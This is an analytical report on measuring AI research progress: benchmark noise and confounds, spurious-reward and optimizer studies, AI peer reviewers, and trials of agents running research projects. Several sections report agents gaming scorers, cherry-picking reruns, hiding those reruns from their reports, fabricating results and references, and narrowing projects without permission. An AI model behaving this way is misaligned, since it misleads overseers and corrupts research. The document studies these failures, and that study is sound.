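The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. DeepScaleR's gain held up. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, also did well in the retest. One such model, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two exams, while the model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

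LIMR and Oat-Zero show why a held-out test is useful. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 exam, far more than chance could explain with ten runs, but nothing on the 2025 exam. Running more seeds on the 2024 exam could not have revealed the problem. Either the training recipe suited the older exam too closely, or the model had already seen its questions. Some of the gain was real, since both models also improved on several larger tests.

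Repeated runs do not remove all of the noise either. For a model that gets 28.7% of 30 questions right, the formula above gives a standard error of 8.3 points, but the starting model's scores had a standard deviation of only 4.8 points across the ten runs because every run used the same 30 questions. The remaining uncertainty, about 6.7 points, comes from which questions the examiners happened to write, and more runs do not reduce it. Some of it cancels when two models take the same exam, but a claim about mathematical ability in general needs more questions.

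Some of the variation came from the test setup, not chance. One model's average on the 2024 exam differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different processors. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, moved scores by up to 15 points. If a team measures its own model but copies the baseline's score from another paper, the difference between the two scores may come from the hardware.

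### An improvement from random rewards

A gain can be far too large to be due to chance and still be misleading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the usual way of training a model to reason about mathematics. The model answers many questions, a program rewards the correct answers, and reinforcement learning makes similar answers more likely. They replaced the reward with worse and worse substitutes and tested Alibaba's popular Qwen2.5-Math-7B model on the 500 questions of the MATH-500 benchmark. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

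| What the program rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A gain of 21.4 points is about seven standard errors, too large to be luck. But random rewards carry no information about mathematics. Researchers had been testing new kinds of reward mainly on Qwen models, and many had reported gains of this size as evidence that their reward worked. On Llama and OLMo, models from other developers, the spurious rewards helped little or not at all, and sometimes made performance worse.

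Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its working, although it cannot run the code. The model was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90% or more. At the original accuracies, a 90% share would lift the overall score from 49.4% to about 58%, and even a 100% share would lift it only to 60.9%. The increase in code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards, unless answers with and without code also became more accurate.

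Shao and colleagues explain in a 2026 revision how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The algorithm, GRPO, makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, and with random rewards these effects should cancel out. But GRPO also limits how far each update can change a word's probability, for instance to 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, while a word with a probability of 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit doesn't restrict its rise. Over many updates, this difference leads the model to do more of what it already tended to do.

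In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that mechanism but argue that it mainly brings out memorised answers. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer for 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen also completed a fifth of the 2024 AIME questions but none from 2025, which may be why LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on the earlier exam.

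Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers ruined its performance. But the model also started out much less sure of its answers to these long calculations than to MATH-500, and by the explanation above, random rewards do little for words with middling probabilities, whether or not the model has memorised anything. The results of Shao and colleagues on the AIME avoid this problem, because the two exams are of the same kind. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, but on the 2025 exam no reward other than the one for correct answers added more than 4.5. With 30 questions per exam, these results are only moderate support for the memorisation explanation.

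A third explanation is that the starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how good the models were before training. In several cases the trained model was worse than the starting model when tested properly. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, not 49.4%. Better test settings alone therefore raise the score by about 15 points, more than two thirds of the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the test's format.

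Researchers still disagree about whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains on Llama and on QwQ, another Alibaba model, and conclude that contamination cannot fully explain them. The Llama result matters most because Llama showed little sign of having memorised the questions, but it conflicts with what the other two teams found. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and identifies the network layers involved. However, it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

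These three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the gain. Researchers can guard against all of them without knowing how much each contributes. One check is a training run with random rewards, which serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. A model trained with the new reward has to outperform both the model trained with random rewards and the untrained model. The second check, and the one Shao and colleagues recommend, is to repeat the experiment on a model from another developer.

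### Speedups over a badly tuned baseline

Optimizers are a clearer example because researchers agree on what to measure. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years. Many papers have claimed that their replacements train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few developers have switched. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the baseline in those papers was a poorly tuned AdamW.

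They first tuned only the learning rate in a recipe that many of these papers had used as the baseline for a 100-million-parameter model. This made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer that is twice as fast as the untuned baseline may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

Optimizers work best with different settings, so giving them all the same ones does not make a comparison fair. For example, the best value for weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each of 11 optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, cycling through the settings until no change helped, and repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.

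After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon from the nanoGPT speedrun, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking could also change late in a run as the learning rate fell, so stopping runs early carries the known risk of getting the ranking wrong.

Even the remaining gain is uncertain. Wen and colleagues mainly compared how much text each optimizer needed rather than how long training took. Muon and its relatives do more calculation at each step, which can add nearly 10% to the time even with good code, and that could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. On the other hand, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for the largest models from smaller ones, so some of the decline in the gain with size might come from the extrapolation. The developers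 of Kimi K2, a much larger model, did adopt a variant of Muon.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a similar study done by another team at the same time, also tuned its optimizers extensively but ranked AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. The other team did most of its tuning with batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, which suited its one to eight GPUs. Wen and colleagues had far more processors running in parallel and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Small batches make each step noisier, and AdEMAMix and Mars average out that noise well. Each team took care to test its optimizers under comparable conditions, but the hardware it had still influenced which one won.

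### What better tools can fix

Free and correct code removes much of this difficulty. Software can record every setting, launch each run with ten seeds, calculate the error bars, and report no winner when the gap is too small. It can also ensure that two models are tested on the same hardware with the same prompt format. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their testing setup as a package that others can run. This work takes little insight, and an AI agent can do it overnight. Researchers who still report a single run of a small model are more likely doing so out of habit than because more runs would be difficult.

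Some noise remains however good the code is. If the true gain is half the standard deviation across seeds, a researcher needs about 126 runs in all to detect it, which would cost about $1.3 million at 7 billion parameters. More compute makes those runs possible, and a better measure reduces the number needed. Going from 30 questions to 500 cuts the uncertainty from the choice of questions to about a quarter. When MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs benchmarks of training speed, designs a benchmark, it measures the noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If identical runs differ by 5%, a benchmark can't rank two systems that differ by 2% unless each has many runs.

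Confounds are different because a researcher has to think of one before testing for it. A program can list every difference between the configurations of two runs, which would have exposed many badly tuned baselines. But such a list misses some confounds. The contamination in Qwen happened before the researchers downloaded the model, so it was not part of any run's configuration. The batch size in the optimizer studies was hard to notice because such a list would leave out any setting shared by every competitor, even one that favours a particular competitor.

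Once someone suspects a confound, the test is often easy. Wu and colleagues only had to cut off the end of each question and see whether the model could complete it. Any team working with Qwen could have done this in an afternoon. Judged by the three questions from the beginning, noise is mostly a compute problem, and careless comparison is a problem that code can solve. Thinking of the confound would remain hard even if code took no effort to write and runs were unlimited, and only a better researcher, human or AI, would do it more reliably.

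### Can AI reviewers find what the authors missed?

An AI system is trained on far more papers than any person could read, so it might recognise a confound known from another field. In the most direct tests, researchers plant errors in published papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 180 errors in machine learning papers. A system based on GPT-5.5 with a structured reviewing procedure caught 81%, and a specialised system called Skepthical caught 77%, but the difference was not significant. Two openly available models trained specifically to review machine learning papers caught less than 3%, so learning to write text that resembles a review evidently did not teach them to check a paper. The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

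For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they missed different ones, so running several is worth the money when a result matters. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This suggests that the systems may also miss confounds, which often involve something a paper doesn't mention, such as how many steps each model trained for.

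Litvak did not measure false alarms, but a reviewer's usefulness depends on them. A system that listed every conceivable objection to every paper would catch all 100 errors, but authors would soon stop reading the list. If each objection takes a week of experiments to rule out, even a moderate number of false alarms would do more harm than the errors.

Tests with planted errors are also limited to known kinds of mistake, because someone has to think of each error in order to plant it. A larger test would still not measure how well AI reviewers find the hardest confounds, which are the ones nobody has thought of yet.

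Experts who judged AI reviews of real papers describe a narrower strength in checking code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected comments from 45 scientists on reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading the code and finding places where it did not match the paper. In one case, Gemini 3.0 noticed that a program might not be detecting a certain kind of genetic data as the paper described. Another expert thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI reviewers were better only at checking the code. These checks are still valuable because few human reviewers have time to read thousands of lines of code, and a mismatch between the code and its description is a confound that can't be seen from the paper alone.

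A reviewer that can run experiments may find more problems than one that only reads. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find the best data mixture for training a model that handles both images and text. The agent raised the score from 58.8% to 62.8%. It also ran experiments to challenge conclusions that the team had drawn from more than 200,000 GPU-hours of earlier work, and uncovered flaws in the benchmarks. This is a single case, described by the people who ran it, but nobody had planted those flaws for the agent to find.

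A fairer test of AI reviewers would use papers whose confounds were discovered only later. Researchers could take the reinforcement learning papers from early 2025 that relied on Qwen and give them to models whose training data ends before Qwen's contamination with test questions became public. They could then count how many of the models flag possible contamination. They would also need to include papers whose results later held up, to count false alarms.

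## What AI agents do when given a whole research project

AI agents get their best results on verifiable tasks, such as Autoresearch and the nanoGPT speedrun, where a program scores the result against a fixed measure. In open-ended research, the researcher must also decide what to measure and what would count as an answer. The person who sets a verifiable task has already made those decisions, so we can't tell from even a perfect score whether the agent could have made them.

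### Nine agents and a fixed score

A striking success on a verifiable task comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. They gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, a problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong, and the strong model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

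PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

*W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and *C* is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. If *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a score of 0.23 means *S* is 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means *S* is 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

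The comparison favours the agents, which had far more working hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so the test data was no longer truly held out. Some agents trained with many seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Still, the agents' best method also worked on new datasets of mathematics and code, so much of the improvement was probably real. Another top method brought no clear gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, though the researchers suspect they adapted it poorly.

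People had made most of the decisions before the agents started. They chose the problem, the score and two models small enough for each training run to finish within two hours, and they removed patterns in the data that would have given away the answers. They also gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score.

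Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. They also doubt that agents need research taste. If taste only means picking the directions that end up scoring best, trying many directions may work just as well, though that argument depends on having a way to score the results.

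In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents develop training methods to counter ten common failures of language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. The measures were again fixed in advance, and Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for how models misbehave in real use.

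### Two research questions without a score

Open-ended work needs a different kind of evaluation, such as blind peer review of AI-written papers. In 2025, the AI Scientist-v2 system produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such successes weak evidence, because papers are easy to generate and developers need not report the rejections. If reviewers accept one in ten weak papers, a developer who submits ten of them has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

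Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS 2026 submission that was not yet public, then asked the submission's authors to grade the agent's paper as if for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. For the "TabPFN" question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models keep producing predictions when new data no longer resembles the old, and the alarm had to go off when accuracy dropped, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

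Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose framework called OpenClaw and had $3,000 of model credit, a separate GPU budget, internet access and five days. The team added a sixth day because the agents' first submissions still failed their own reviews. The team rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
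| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw. Their success surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

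The weaknesses were in the research. In the Personas project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a related list. A model can score well just by picking up vocabulary, so the measure is close to circular. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, knew from experience that those signals don't work, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm the agent proposed instead was largely a copy of earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

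Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and describe five failure modes:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as findings.
- They did not find creative ways around problems. When a reviewer criticised the design of an experiment, they added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of designing a better experiment.
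- They did not back out of failing approaches. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and spent the rest of the project on a negative result.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use it.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

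The agents received plenty of criticism. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its final reviews raised most of the graders' objections, including the doubtful word lists, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in an outside AI reviewing tool that was more lenient than the other reviewers.

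Kirgis and colleagues found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented to make a paper more appealing. The helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Late in the Personas project, the agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned its own main claim. One grader found it somewhat interesting that, according to the project, a model can learn the style of a misaligned model without learning to behave badly.

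### How far two rejections can be trusted

A poor framework can make a good model perform badly, so the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent framework. Most of the failures recurred, including experiments that were too small and the lack of a new contribution. The model made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find and use a dataset with a real shift, whereas Opus 4.8 had worked almost entirely with artificial ones.

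Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. In a side comment, the Personas grader wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint an outside reviewer would not have made. One member of the core team was also an author of the original TabPFN paper. These biases could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or two, but they are unlikely to explain the circular measure or the general claim drawn from a few failed signals.

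The trial also didn't test how a human researcher would do on the same question in six days. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since they did not use the time they had. But the agents had to submit a paper and had no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A human researcher with the same deadline might also have ended up with a weak negative result.

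In pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who lead the project, describe the findings as tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) and plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models. They also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed the trial and interpreted its results.

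### Rediscovering a method that already exists

In InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, agents choose their own method and receive a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first trial. The agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of a language model's training that would beat a strong baseline. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had no prior exposure to the SDPO paper and no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $7,500 at $2.50 an hour.

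Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, apparently because the model copied existing techniques. The method also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

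Both models claimed more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, so that random variation looked like improvement. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report entirely. Both reports also described the new techniques at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to check every result.

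By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they only had to make the method work, not discover it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report didn't name SDPO or any other source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. No model in any of these trials matched the original result.

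In the main trial, a model has to predict what will work and then carry it out. In these later trials it already knows that SDPO works, so the remaining shortfall comes from carrying out the idea. Fable 5.1 may have stopped too early, since a sound method can look useless until its settings are right, as happened with one of the speedrun's records.

The comparison sets a high bar for the agents, because Epoch AI chose SDPO for its success, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have found anything as good. An agent that gets 15% of the way to a successful paper may therefore be more than 15% of the way to a typical human result. The trial also covers only one method, and an agent might do better or worse with another.

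### More than a hundred papers at a time

Larger trials are less detailed but show how often each failure occurs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 13 topics in computer science. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, choosing its own question and running the experiments for each paper. The agents worked in ResearchArena, a simple framework that gave them only brief guidelines, and produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

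An AI reviewer that read only the text gave the papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10. That falls between its averages for 100 human papers that the ICLR conference had accepted (5.59) and 100 that it had rejected (5.34). However, the score is weak evidence of quality, because the AI reviewer put the accepted papers only 0.25 points above the rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points above.

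Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers inspect the code and logs as well, and every agent's average score fell. Pairs of the researchers also checked each paper by hand. They judged none of the 117 good enough for a leading conference and recorded four kinds of problem.

| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contradicts the code or recorded results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
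| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex planned the fewest experiments, which limited what its papers could show, but it often described them honestly as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most, more than 13 per project, and sometimes invented results for experiments it had not run. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones.

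Codex repeated the eight topics that needed a GPU, this time on newer, faster processors, and its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experimental design, not compute, limits the agents. That is plausible for projects this small, but a few dollars' worth of work on a single processor is a weak test of what agents could do with more resources. The three models also date from early 2026 or before, and each has since been overtaken.

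*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more recent trial of stronger models. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, and three are in scientific machine learning. About half have no single number to improve. One of these is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

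The scientists chose the direction of each project and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The agents saw those conditions before they started, and they had the original code and data and no time limit. Nine agents attempted every problem and produced 135 papers, working an average of about 14 hours on each. None met all the conditions.

The strict standard partly explains why no paper passed. A paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 40 conditions would meet all of them only 13% of the time. But 114 of the papers failed on integrity alone. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the integrity conditions include whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. Most often, these papers claimed work the agent had not done or reported numbers that conflicted with its own records.

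Six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 passed it on four problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have been lenient with its own papers. The ranking still fits the idea that newer models report their work more accurately, at least among OpenAI's models.

Lee and colleagues found some of the same weaknesses in the logs that Kirgis and colleagues had found. The agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach, and reduced the scope of a project without permission.

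*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) instead compares agents' choices with those behind 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. In 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reach the human authors' main decisions. This is weaker evidence that the agents do poor research, because a different decision can be just as good.

### Which difficulty each failure belongs to

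Many of these failures have little to do with the four difficulties of research.

| Difficulty | Failures in the trials |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Agents without assigned directions crowd into a few ideas; they make the question smaller after a setback |
| Predicting what will work | They settle on an approach within hours, stay with one that is failing, or give up on one that works |
| Waiting for compute | No failure in these trials is mainly of this kind |
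| Telling a real result from noise or a confound | They repeat runs and keep the best; they draw conclusions from tests that are too small, artificial data, circular measures or old baselines |
| None of the four | They ignore instructions, leave budgets unused, misreport results and write unclearly |

The failures in the last row are accidental in Brooks's sense, because they come from the tool doing the research rather than from the research itself. In ResearchArena, the text contradicted the records in 5% of one agent's papers and 77% of another's, although both agents had the same topics and guidelines. If the research itself caused these failures, the two rates would probably be closer together.

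Ordinary software can already prevent some of these failures by counting pages or restarting an agent that stops early, as Lee and colleagues did up to five times per project. It is harder to keep an agent from forgetting instructions over several days, because it has to keep condensing its record of the project to fit the amount of text it can process. Better memory should help, and the problem doesn't look permanent. Misreporting may persist for longer. An agent trained to produce impressive papers can earn a higher reward by overstating its results, so more training could make misreporting worse unless the reward also depends on honest reporting.

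Picking the best of many runs is also partly an incentive problem, since the agents in InnovationEval knew they were doing it. A laboratory can address this without a better model by fixing the number of runs in advance and having separate software retest the winner with new seeds. Noticing that a measure is circular, or that a few failed attempts do not prove a method impossible, takes judgement. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations raised the right objections, but the agents had difficulty recognising which ones were fatal.

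The lack of failures caused by too little compute suggests only that current agents reach the limits of their judgement before they run out of compute. It does not show that compute is plentiful, because the organisers chose questions that fitted their budgets, and Wen and colleagues deliberately picked small models. A better researcher with the same budget might have used all of it and needed more.

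Agents should get better at predicting what will work, because they can often learn the outcome of an experiment within hours and keep a record of it. They are worse at deciding when to abandon an approach. The TabPFN agent stayed with a failing project for too long, while Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO too soon, so an instruction to be more persistent would have made the TabPFN agent worse. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their first conclusions.

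Choosing a research question looks like the most persistent problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers without any research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at about workshop level and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. People still influenced the choice of question, because the one or two sentences they wrote to set the research area changed what kind of research the agents did.

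In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than he had, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. A leading scientist is a high bar, and results from political science may not apply to machine learning. If they do, agents may soon overcome the poor experimental design seen in ResearchArena but take longer to improve at choosing questions.

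Training could close these gaps in judgement if developers had a reliable way to score open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide one, because the reviewers were better at criticising the agents' papers than the agents were at improving them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. In ResearchArena, the reviewer that read only the text recommended 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If such a reviewer judged all of ICLR's submissions, only 41% of the papers it recommended would be ones that the conference accepts, compared with about 32% of submissions overall. Experts who know the question are better judges, but a shadow evaluation takes them days for each paper, and reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of scored attempts.

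## What happened to research speed when AI began writing the code

Trials of whole projects show what agents do without help, but in the leading laboratories people still choose the questions while agents do most of the programming. This makes 2026 a good test of Brooks's argument. If choosing, predicting, waiting and checking limit research, then when a laboratory suddenly has far more code, the pace at which its models improve should rise much less than the amount of code.

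According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude models now write more than 90% of the company's code. Each contributor added 2.5 times as much code per day to Anthropic's shared programs in late 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. The pace of progress has therefore risen far less than the amount of code, as Brooks would have expected, but a doubling is still a lot. How well this fits his argument depends on what the code and progress figures measure.

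### Longer tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published accounts of its own researchers' work in September and November 2026. In September, it said researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. The November figures below come from a summary by The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

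| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at customer prices | $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but the mix of tasks also changed. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones. If researchers delegate better and routine tasks go from 26% to 72% of what they hand over, the success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The actual rise probably came from both better models and better delegation. In the six months before the September account, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour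 tasks.

Success also varied with the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. So the tasks agents do well and the tasks they do badly don't divide neatly into coding and thinking. Inference code may be hard because it has to fit a large existing system, and Brooks counted that kind of conformity as essential difficulty.

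Spending and running time measure effort rather than results, so an agent that makes no progress all night still adds more than a workday to the total running time. A survey of 101 people at OpenAI comes closer to measuring value. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If we take that answer at face value, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive.

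### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas behind recent models came from. The interviewees credited people with all the sampled ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

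This evidence is weak, because people are poor at remembering who thought of what in a long collaboration, and the sample may have missed ideas that came from agents. But the change between the two models matters more than anything in the table above. An agent that only writes code lets a laboratory test its researchers' ideas faster. If it also contributes good ideas, a larger share of experiments succeed, so the same number of GPUs produces more improvements.

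Planning makes up a small share of the agents' output, which is consistent with people still setting the direction. But the amount of text is a poor guide to who decides, because one sentence is enough to abandon a program that took pages to write.

### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic uses an index to estimate the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, weighting each task by the time a person would need for it. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it may be too high or too low.

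Even if the tasks Claude led took no human time, the other 74% of the work would remain, and by Amdahl's law the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, much of the gain must come from help with work that people still lead.

People also have to check what agents produce. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI had a similar problem in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, it released a large set of results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects laboratories to have the same problem when agents generate more candidate improvements than anyone has time to replicate.

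### METR's measurement of progress

The most thorough outside study is METR's assessment of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

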